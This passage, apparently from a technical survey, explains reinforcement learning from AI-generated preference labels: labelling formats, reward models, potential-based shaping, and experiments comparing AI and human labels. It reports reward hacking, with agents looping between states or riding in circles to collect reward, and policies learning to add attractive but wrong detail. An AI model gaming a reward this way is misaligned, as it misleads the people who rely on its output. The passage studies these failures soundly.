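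Researchers who show the labeller images of the two states still have to adapt the images and the prompt to the task. Müller and Kudenko deleted coloured markers from the scene because they might distract the labeller. For a simulated kitchen, they added instructions to judge the state of the target object first and the distance to the gripper second. Katkuri and colleagues made the robot arm transparent and moved the camera closer to the object. For a button-pressing task, they told the labeller to compare how much of the button's dark grey shaft was still visible. They tried several camera positions but still had trouble with grasping tasks.

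However well it is prepared, a single image doesn't show whether the arm is moving towards the drawer or away from it, and a fixed camera can hide depth. Even with complete information, the goal may not determine which state is better. Müller and Kudenko give the example of one state in which the robot has lost its grip but the object is closer to the target, and another in which the grip is firm but the object has moved less.

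### Short sequences

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the two-step format and used Google's Gemini as the labeller. To show movement, they gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each attempt. A single frame showed too little of what the agent had done, while 30 frames made the queries much slower. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours.

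On four Meta-World tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, against 62% for RL-VLM-F. Luu and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, so the improvement may not come from the extra frames.

### Ranked lists

Katkuri and colleagues asked the labeller to rank three, four or five images from best to worst in a single call. A ranking of five images implies an order for ten pairs. Their training objective treats the ranking as a series of choices, first of the best image overall, then of the best of the rest, and so on. For two images, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

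In the main experiment, each method issued four queries in each of 182 training rounds. The last row shows results for training on the simulator's true reward.

| Query | Model calls per run | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, two steps | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Two images, one step | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Three images ranked | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
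| Four images ranked | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Five images ranked | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No format did best on every task, and many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 percentage points. A call with five images also uses more input than a call with two, so counting calls understates how much input long lists use.

How the images are chosen may matter more than how many there are. With only one ranking of three images per round, selecting images at random led to 27% success at opening the drawer, while selecting them from different stages of the task led to 93%. The comparison used only three training runs per method, but the gap is large.

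The prompt required a complete order even when the differences were subtle, so the labeller couldn't declare a tie. As with marks for texts, it couldn't record a preference cycle either.

### Ratings

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemini rate single images or short sequences on a scale with levels such as "very bad", "ok" and "very good". They argue that a comparison conveys little information and needs roughly twice as much input as a rating. If both attempts are equally bad, a labeller comparing them may also report a difference that doesn't exist, and discarding such pairs wastes the query, whereas ratings can record that both attempts were bad.

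Early in training, when almost every attempt is bad, all the examples in a batch may have the same rating, and the reward model learns to predict that rating for everything. Comparisons are less prone to this problem, since one item in each pair is usually preferred. Luu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by including examples of every rating in each batch and giving rare ratings more weight. They report that their method produced better policies than earlier methods based on vision-language models, including RL-VLM-F.

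### How much an answer can tell the learner

The number of possible answers limits how much information each format can provide. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two images provides at most 1 bit. A ranking of $K$ images has $K!$ possible answers and provides at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is about 2.6 for three images and 6.9 for five. A five-level rating provides at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits about a single image.

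Real answers carry less information than their format allows. If 90% of ratings are "very bad" and the other four levels share the rest equally, a rating carries 0.67 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the information further. Comparisons that are right 75% of the time, with errors at random, carry 0.19 bits each, and those that are right 60% of the time carry 0.03. Müller and Kudenko's small models were right in about 48% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the task. At that accuracy, using a more accurate labeller could add far more information than changing the format.

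### Other ways to get a reward from a language model

Comparisons, rankings and ratings all train a reward model on a language model's judgements. Researchers have also tried several more direct methods:

- Direct scores. The language model gives each state a number, which serves as the reward.
- Embeddings. A model such as CLIP turns the camera image and a written goal into two lists of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between the lists.
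- Code. The language model writes a program that computes the reward from the variables of the environment.
- Direct control. The language model chooses the actions itself, and no reward is needed.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared these approaches in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025). According to Müller and Kudenko's summary, reward models trained on AI preferences worked best. Direct scores missed distinctions that mattered in complex environments, and embeddings often didn't match the true goal. Code matched the goal better, but required a useful symbolic description of the environment. The language models also reasoned unreliably about how actions would change the environment. Even the preference-based rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

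Other experiments mostly show the same advantage over embeddings, but its size varies. On six Meta-World tasks, Tu and colleagues' method averaged 75% success, against 27% for a method based on CLIP. However, they took the CLIP figures from an earlier paper, and CLIP did better on one task, closing a drawer (100% against 74%). When Luu and colleagues trained policies on a fixed set of recorded attempts, RL-VLM-F averaged 62% and CLIP rewards 60%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

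Code has the advantage that people can read and edit it. But the language model needs access to the environment's variables, which a physical robot may not provide, and testing each version of the code can take a full training run.

In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues tried having a language model play NetHack directly, but the agent made no progress. They thought that much more work on the prompt might have helped. By contrast, their labeller only had to judge short messages, and the agent learned which keys to press through ordinary reinforcement learning.

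## Turning comparisons into rewards

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every answer or every step, and preference labels don't supply one directly. For text, developers either fit a reward model to the labels or have the labeller score each new answer while the policy trains. For an agent that moves through many states, they must also decide whether to reward the current state's score or the change in score since the previous state. If they reward the score itself, the agent can sometimes collect more reward by moving back and forth between states than by finishing its task.

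### Copying the labeller into a reward model

Lee and colleagues used the usual method and fitted a reward model to their soft labels with the cross-entropy loss. They point out that this is a form of distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They built the reward model from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is much smaller than their labeller. The large model only had to label the pairs, and the small one then scored every answer the policy wrote.

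On summaries set aside for testing, the reward model trained on AI labels scored the summary people preferred higher 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the AI-label model scored the preferred response higher 67.8% of the time and the human-label model 76.0%. For harmlessness, the rates were 69.7% and 72.1%. The human-label models had an advantage because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels.

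A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of summary labels, one more accurate than the other. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels scored 77.9% on the test, and the other scored 74.2%, but people preferred the policy that came from the more accurate labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result.

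Fitting can also correct labelling mistakes. Lin and colleagues compared both the labels and the fitted scores with a known correct order in three grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a target square. In the simplest one, the open model Mixtral labelled 76% of pairs correctly, while the scores fitted to its labels ordered 89% correctly. Across four labellers and three grid worlds, the fitted scores were never less accurate than the labels. Each state gets a single score that has to fit many labels at once, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. It helps that the correct order in these worlds is a single ranking.

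### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model goes stale when training has made the policy's answers unlike those in the labelled pairs. Suppose the labelled summaries are all one to three sentences long and the labeller usually prefers the longer one. The reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher. That works for summaries of up to three sentences, but once the policy writes ten-sentence summaries, there are no labels to show that the extra length has stopped helping.

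Lee and colleagues describe the remedy, collecting new labels and fitting a new reward model, as time-consuming. In *RL-VLM-F* (Yufei Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), labelling continues throughout training, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it.

### Marks from the labeller during training

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. The prompt tells the labeller that it is an expert rater of summaries and asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). It then gives the Reddit post and one summary, and ends with "SCORE:". The software then computes the expected mark:

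$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x).$$

Here $P(i \mid y, x)$ is the labeller's rescaled probability of mark $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The last step converts the expected mark $s$ to a scale from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but the obvious one is $(s-5.5)/4.5$, which turns an expected mark of 7.1 into 0.36.

The labeller can't go stale as a reward model does, because it was never fitted to the answers of an early policy, but it may still score unusual answers wrongly. The method needs no labelled pairs, but the labeller has to run on every answer the policy writes, so Lee and colleagues used a small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, to save computation. For helpfulness, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and training still improved the policy. People preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF with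 a labeller of the same size. Lee and colleagues attribute this to avoiding both staleness and what is lost in distilling the labeller's preferences into a reward model.

Marking every state is usually impractical for an agent in a simulator. A run of a million steps would need a million marks, whereas Müller and Kudenko used about 5,000 comparisons.

### Scores and changes in score

An agent may visit hundreds of states in an episode, and a reward model can score each of them. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the score of state $s$. One option is to use the score itself as the reward:

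$$r_t = \Phi(s_t).$$

RL-VLM-F uses direct scores of this kind. Lin and colleagues instead used the change in score:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

Suppose an agent starts in a state with a score of 1. The goal has a score of 5 and is four steps away, through states with scores of 2, 3 and 4. The agent can walk to the goal, which ends the episode, or it can alternate between the first two states for ten steps.

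| Reward | Ten steps back and forth | Four steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| Score changes, undiscounted | 5 × 1 − 5 × 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Using the scores directly as rewards gives the agent more reward for following the loop than for reaching the goal, even though all the scores are in the correct order. If the rewards are changes in score instead, the agent loses on each step down what it gained on the step up.

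The total under direct scores also depends on a number that the labels can't determine. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so lowering every score by 3 fits the labels equally well. The loop then earns −15 and the walk earns 2, so the agent should head for the goal. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't affect score changes.

Developers usually adjust direct scores before training on them. Lin and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. Klissarov and colleagues reduced the reward for NetHack messages that kept reappearing. These adjustments often have to be tuned for each task.

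Score changes also need adjusting, because without discounting they add up to the final score minus the first one. An agent that takes a thousand steps to reach the goal then earns the same total of 4 as one that takes four steps. Lin and colleagues therefore subtracted a small penalty at every step in most of their experiments. They tested several penalties in a grid world with a locked door, using scores trained on correct labels. Score changes worked about equally well with every penalty, but with direct scores, many of the penalties kept the agent from learning at all. Discounting the rewards by 0.99 per step also worked well with score changes. Each setting had only three training runs.

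### What conflicting labels do to the scores

Another reason Lin and colleagues used score changes is that they wanted an agent to get no reward for moving between two states when a labeller can't tell them apart and gives conflicting answers.

Let $c$ be the share of answers that prefer state A to state B, and $\Delta$ the gap between their scores. The share acts as a soft label, so the best fit is $\sigma(\Delta) = c$, which gives

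$$\Delta = \ln \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

If four of five answers favor A, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The gap is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for three of five and 0 for an even split.

Lin and colleagues' theorem states that the two scores converge as $c$ approaches one half. At an even split, the pair's loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(p(1-p)\big)$, where $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Its minimum is $\log 2$, reached only at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the scores are equal. A step between the two states then earns 0 if the reward is the change in score, but if the reward is the score itself, the agent still receives their shared score at every step it spends in either state.

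They illustrated the effect in a grid world with two locked doors. When every label was an even split, all squares got the same score. When only the labels for one block of squares were evenly split, the scores outside that block still rose along the route to the target.

The theorem applies to one pair at a time, and labels on other pairs can still separate the two scores. Suppose answers about A and B split evenly, but 80% prefer A to a third state C, and 80% prefer C to B. The best fit to all three comparisons puts A's score about 0.83 above B's, so the model predicts that A beats B 70% of the time. The theorem also doesn't protect against a labeller that makes the same mistake every time, because five wrong answers out of five produce a large gap in the wrong direction.

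### Tests with one answer per pair

Conflicting answers are easiest to see when the labeller judges the same pair repeatedly. Lin and colleagues first tested score changes with only one answer per pair, so any conflict had to come from different pairs of similar states. They used four labellers (GPT-4, Llama-3 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Mixtral) and trained five policies for each combination of labeller, task and reward.

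In the grid worlds, score changes worked better as rewards than direct scores in most cases. With labels from GPT-4 or the larger Llama, which were right at least 89% of the time, score changes led to the fastest learning and the best final results. In the two worlds with locked doors, they matched or beat the environment's own reward, which the agent receives only on reaching the target. With labels from Mixtral or the smaller Llama, which were right only 54% to 65% of the time, neither kind of reward produced a working policy in those two worlds.

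The differences were smaller in the three robot simulations. Score changes beat direct scores at moving an arm to a target and came close to the simulator's hand-written reward. On the other tasks, they did slightly better than direct scores or about as well when the labeller was strong. The clearest gain was on the one-legged hopping robot, with GPT-4 or the larger Llama.

Direct scores did better than score changes when the labeller was weak, especially with Mixtral and the smaller Llama. For the hopping robot, Lin and colleagues blame their prompt about speed, but the form of the reward may have added to the problem. A robot that hops at a steady speed with a high score earns that score at every step under direct scores, but almost nothing under score changes, which mainly reward speeding up. This can't be the whole explanation, because score changes worked well on the same robot with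 the stronger labellers. Still, score changes suit tasks with a destination better than tasks where the agent has to keep something going.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers knew the danger of rewarding progress long before AI labels. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

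A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add such hints safely. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to the task's own reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. The best policies for the new reward are exactly the best policies for the old one. This is potential-based shaping.

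The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. This holds even if $\Phi$ is wrong. A potential fitted to wrong labels sends the agent in the wrong direction at first, but later shaping rewards cancel whatever it gains that way.

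The same holds from any point partway through an episode. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, shows that shaping lowers the expected future reward from state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does next. The best action in each state therefore remains the best, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

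Some steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step from a potential of 1 to a potential of 2 earns 0.98, and the step back loses 1.01. After ten steps back and forth, the discounted total is about −0.10. If the loop goes on forever, the total approaches −1, the same as for every other policy starting in the same state.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that otherwise the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains in the total. The agent then earns extra for finishing in a state with a high potential, whether or not that state completes the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the same rule applies when the software cuts off a training episode after a fixed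 number of steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

### Why score changes alone lack the guarantee

Lin and colleagues describe their reward as potential-based, but unlike the 1999 formula, it doesn't discount the new state's score, doesn't set the score to zero at the end, and replaces the task's own reward instead of adding to it. Müller and Kudenko point out that the method can therefore learn policies that aren't the best for the task.

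A small example shows how. From a start with a score of 0, one path leads through state $a$ to the goal, and the other leads through state $b$ to a dead end. The task pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The labeller has made a mistake and prefers the second path, so the fitted scores are 1 for $a$, 2 for the goal, 2 for $b$ and 3 for the dead end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are:

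| Reward | Through $a$ to the goal | Through $b$ to the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score changes alone | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Task reward plus score changes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Shaping gives the agent 1.8 for moving to $b$, then subtracts 2 when the episode ends, which discounts to 1.8 and cancels the gain. When score changes are used as rewards, the agent keeps the gain, and adding the task's own reward isn't enough to make the goal the better choice.

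The missing discount causes trouble even if episodes never end. The discounted sum of Lin and colleagues' rewards, without the step penalty, is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \Phi(s_t).$$

The second term is the total that direct scores would give, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. In a task without an end, discounting therefore makes the policy that is best for score changes also the best for direct scores, which score changes were supposed to replace. An agent may still learn differently from the two rewards, which could explain why they gave different results in practice.

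Lin and colleagues couldn't have fixed this just by adopting the exact formula, because without a task reward every policy would have the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent would have nothing to learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also limits the guarantee to rewards that are added to a task's own reward, not ones that replace it. So potential-based shaping can protect an agent from bad labels only if the task already has a correct reward, such as 1 for an open drawer, and there usually isn't one for training a chatbot to be helpful.

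### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem identifies the best policies but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper gives an example on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where the potential of each square was the true value of being there, the best guidance a potential can give. The agent begins with a guess of how much reward each action will bring. When this guess was 0 for every action, the agent learned the task quickly, but when it was 1 or −1, the agent still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

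Discounting can also penalise progress. If $\Phi(s)$ is positive, a step that raises the potential by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ receives a negative shaping reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.800, the threshold is about 0.008, so a step up to 0.805 gives a shaping reward of about −0.003. A robot arm that moves slowly towards a handle may receive a small penalty like this on every step. The best policy is still the same, but the shaping reward discourages movement towards the handle.

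A potential fitted to AI labels also changes during training as new labels arrive. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential from when the agent left the old state for that state, and the potential from when it reached the new state for the new one. Many algorithms also store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma explains that if an algorithm reuses a step with an old potential for one state and a newer one for the other, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the latest potential is sound at any given moment, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems and may learn less smoothly.

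### Shaping with small vision-language models

In 2026, Müller and Kudenko applied potential-based shaping to preference labels from the two small vision-language models described in the previous section. They fitted a score $r(s)$ to the labels and defined the potential as

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(s)\big),$$

with zero at terminal states. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. The task paid 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position, so the potential always stayed below the reward for success. After each round of labelling, they recomputed the shaping rewards of all stored steps with the new potential.

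They compared this with RL-VLM-F on seven tasks, using five training runs per method. To make the comparison fair, they added the task's reward to RL-VLM-F's direct scores. Both methods used the same small labellers and were evaluated by the discounted task reward their trained policies collected.

| Task | Label accuracy | Shaping, compared with task reward alone | Direct scores plus task reward |
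|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | Better | About as good as shaping |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |
| Open a door | 49% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Better | About as good as shaping |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | Better | Interfered with learning |
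| Switch on a light | 60% | Better | Interfered with learning |

Always choosing the first image would be right about half the time, so the labels for the drawer and the door were no better than guessing. On the button task, shaping beat a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the button. The last three tasks were in a simulated kitchen, where the agents learned more slowly and less reliably.

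Label accuracy doesn't explain when direct scores failed. They worked for the window, where the labels were 55% accurate, but failed for the stove burner, where the labels were 70% accurate. The damage presumably depends on which states the mistakes involve, not just on how many there are. Wrongly favouring one state that the agent can easily stay in may do more harm than many mistakes about states it only passes through.

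The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues designed for larger labellers and for tasks that have no reward of their own. But it shows that, given the same poor labels and a correct task reward, shaping is the safer way to use the labels.

On the four tasks outside the kitchen, raising the number of comparisons per round from 5 to 10 improved results, but 20 and 40 gave results similar to 10. A loss function meant to be less sensitive to wrong labels made no difference.

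### Labels that are wrong on purpose

Müller and Kudenko tested the guarantee directly by replacing the vision-language model with a program that had the correct answer and reversed it at a chosen rate. They trained 20 policies on the door-opening task for each accuracy level.

More accurate labels led to faster learning, and 60% accuracy was enough for a clear benefit. Below 50%, the potential mostly rewarded moving away from the goal, and the agents started out worse than agents with no shaping. But even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door and eventually overtook those trained on the task reward alone.

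It is surprising that a completely reversed hint helps, and the theorem doesn't predict it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential makes the agent explore more efficiently, even in the wrong direction. With the task reward alone, an agent gets no feedback until it opens the door by chance, and many such runs in their experiments never succeeded. A misled agent at least moves around systematically, and once it has opened the door, the task's reward outweighs the bad hint. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single task, and an agent in a larger environment might never reach the goal while the labels steer it away.

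## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

The most direct test of AI labels is to train two policies that differ only in whether a human or an AI model labelled the pairs, then have people compare their answers. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversations, and giving harmless answers in conversations that invite harmful ones.

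PaLM 2 Large relabelled pairs that people had already labelled, about 92,000 for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of conversation. For each task, one reward model was trained on the human labels and another on the AI labels. Each reward model was then used to train a policy built from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The summary policies started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries from Reddit, and the conversation policies started from a general instruction-following model.

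Raters ranked the policies' answers to the same prompt from best to worst, without ties, and three people rated each set. For harmlessness, they instead marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe. Raters may favour longer answers, and the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy (about 160 characters against 132), so Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

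| Result | As rated | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels preferred to starting policy | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to starting policy | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels preferred to starting policy | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
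| Harmless answers, starting policy | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, AI labels | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, AI labels and human labels led to equally good policies, as far as the raters could tell. For both policies, more than half of the improvement in summaries disappears at equal length. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone. On another dataset, from Stanford, neither kind of label led to a meaningful improvement after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

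The comparison is strong because both reward models learned from the same pairs and people judged the final answers. But the people who rated the policies were not the ones who had labelled the training data, which came from datasets OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier. The policy trained on AI labels may have scored higher on harmlessness because PaLM 2's labels matched the raters' idea of harm more closely than the original labellers' did. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Lee and colleagues also used a language model's judgments, along with their own reading, to choose the final version of every policy, including those trained on human labels.

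### Labellers no larger than the policy

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy trained on its labels. When Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small to label summaries instead, people still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 68% of the time. The difference from the 71% with PaLM 2 Large wasn't statistically significant, and at equal summary length both figures are 59%.

This is surprising, because the small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. It also weakens the earlier evidence that a two-point gain in label accuracy produces noticeably better summaries. At equal length, the 59% preference in that comparison falls to 55%.

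In the helpfulness experiment with direct RLAIF, where the labeller was the starting policy itself, people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although their own labeller was PaLM 2. Each pair of summaries needed two queries, one for each order of the summaries. Each query used about 830 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 61 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand. For the human label, they applied a commercial rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to a post and two summaries with 304 words in total. Neither estimate includes the cost of setting up the labelling or training human labellers.

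### Labels or better demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a policy learns anything from a strong model's preference labels that it wouldn't learn from that model's own answers. Many open models at the time were trained first on demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels by the stronger GPT-4, so their improvement in the second stage might have come from switching to a better source.

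Sharma and colleagues used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared four ways of training the same base model:

- GPT-3.5 demonstrations for all prompts.
- GPT-3.5 demonstrations for 10% of prompts, then GPT-4 labels for the other 90%.
- GPT-4 demonstrations for all prompts.
- GPT-4 demonstrations for 10% of prompts, then GPT-4 labels for the other 90%.

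They gave most prompts to the labelling stage because demonstrations beyond the first 10% had added little in a test with Llama 7B. They also repeated the main comparisons with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

For the labelling stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The objective with the Kullback-Leibler brake has a known best policy, which gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

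$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this reward into the cross-entropy loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

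Training can now adjust the policy directly. DPO still assumes a single ranking, since the policy's own probabilities imply one score for each answer.

The test favoured AI labels because GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same prompt it had used for labelling. The win rate was how often a model's answers to 805 instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model. Even so, GPT-4's labels added little that its demonstrations couldn't. After training on GPT-3.5 demonstrations, adding GPT-4 labels could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. Training on GPT-4 demonstrations alone did as well or better with every base model, and adding GPT-4 labels after that helped little or not at all. The results with Claude were similar.

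Sharma and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a simulation with 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model then works better than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the policy's own answers, because those pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. The simulation fits their experiments only loosely, because in the experiments one answer in each pair came from the model that wrote the demonstrations.

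The choice of base model affected the win rate more than whose answers were in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and the demonstrations they write may be worse than the answers they would choose. For a language model, reading two long answers can take more compute than writing one.

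The objection does apply to part of Lee and colleagues' result. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the human-written Reddit summaries 79% of the time, so the starting policy had learned from fairly weak demonstrations. PaLM 2 Large might have written better summaries, and imitating those might have brought much of the same improvement. But a stronger source can't explain the result of the helpfulness experiment in which the labeller and the starting policy were the same model.

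### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that comparisons can teach a model something even when both answers are worse than its own. They took an AI-labelled dataset, removed the answers from models about as good as Llama 3 or better, and trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

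| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitation pulls the model down towards the weak answers, while DPO uses the difference between them. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 bold headings per answer. Imitating answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit.

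Geng and colleagues then removed the labeller. The original recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had GPT-4o score answers from many strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. The resulting 8-billion-parameter policy matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks.

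This result counts against the idea that preference training works only by passing on a stronger model's ability. It also weakens the case for AI labels, because a rule based on model size worked as well at almost no expense. The benchmarks mostly measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so the rule might work less well for training tone or tact.

The preferred answer does have to be better on average. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a similar experiment, the average score fell. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models and people short of time to simulate unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. Training on the demonstrations still helped somewhat, but DPO on the comparisons brought no further improvement. They got better results by using the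 comparisons to decide when a model's answer should replace a human demonstration, then training on the corrected demonstrations.

### When AI labels made answers less correct

Raters can prefer an answer for its style even if it fails to do what the user asked. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore collected two judgements on 240 Chinese prompts. Raters chose between the trained policy's answer and the starting policy's, and marked each answer satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful. The policy had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels.

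| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62.9% | – |
| Basic AI labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic AI labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Mixed labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Training on basic AI labels produced answers that people liked more, but fewer of the answers were satisfactory. The policy had learned to add detail, some of it wrong. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical poem, it added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

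The labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5 agreed with human checkers on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple choice, where it tended to favour detailed and attractive answers over correct ones. A consistent preference for detail is a form of bias. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as high in noise and low in bias.

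Li and colleagues changed the labelling for mathematics and multiple choice:

1. The labeller extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against a known correct answer.
2. Every correct response beats every incorrect one. Pairs of incorrect responses have no effect on the reward model.
3. The labeller compares the reasoning of the correct responses with each other.

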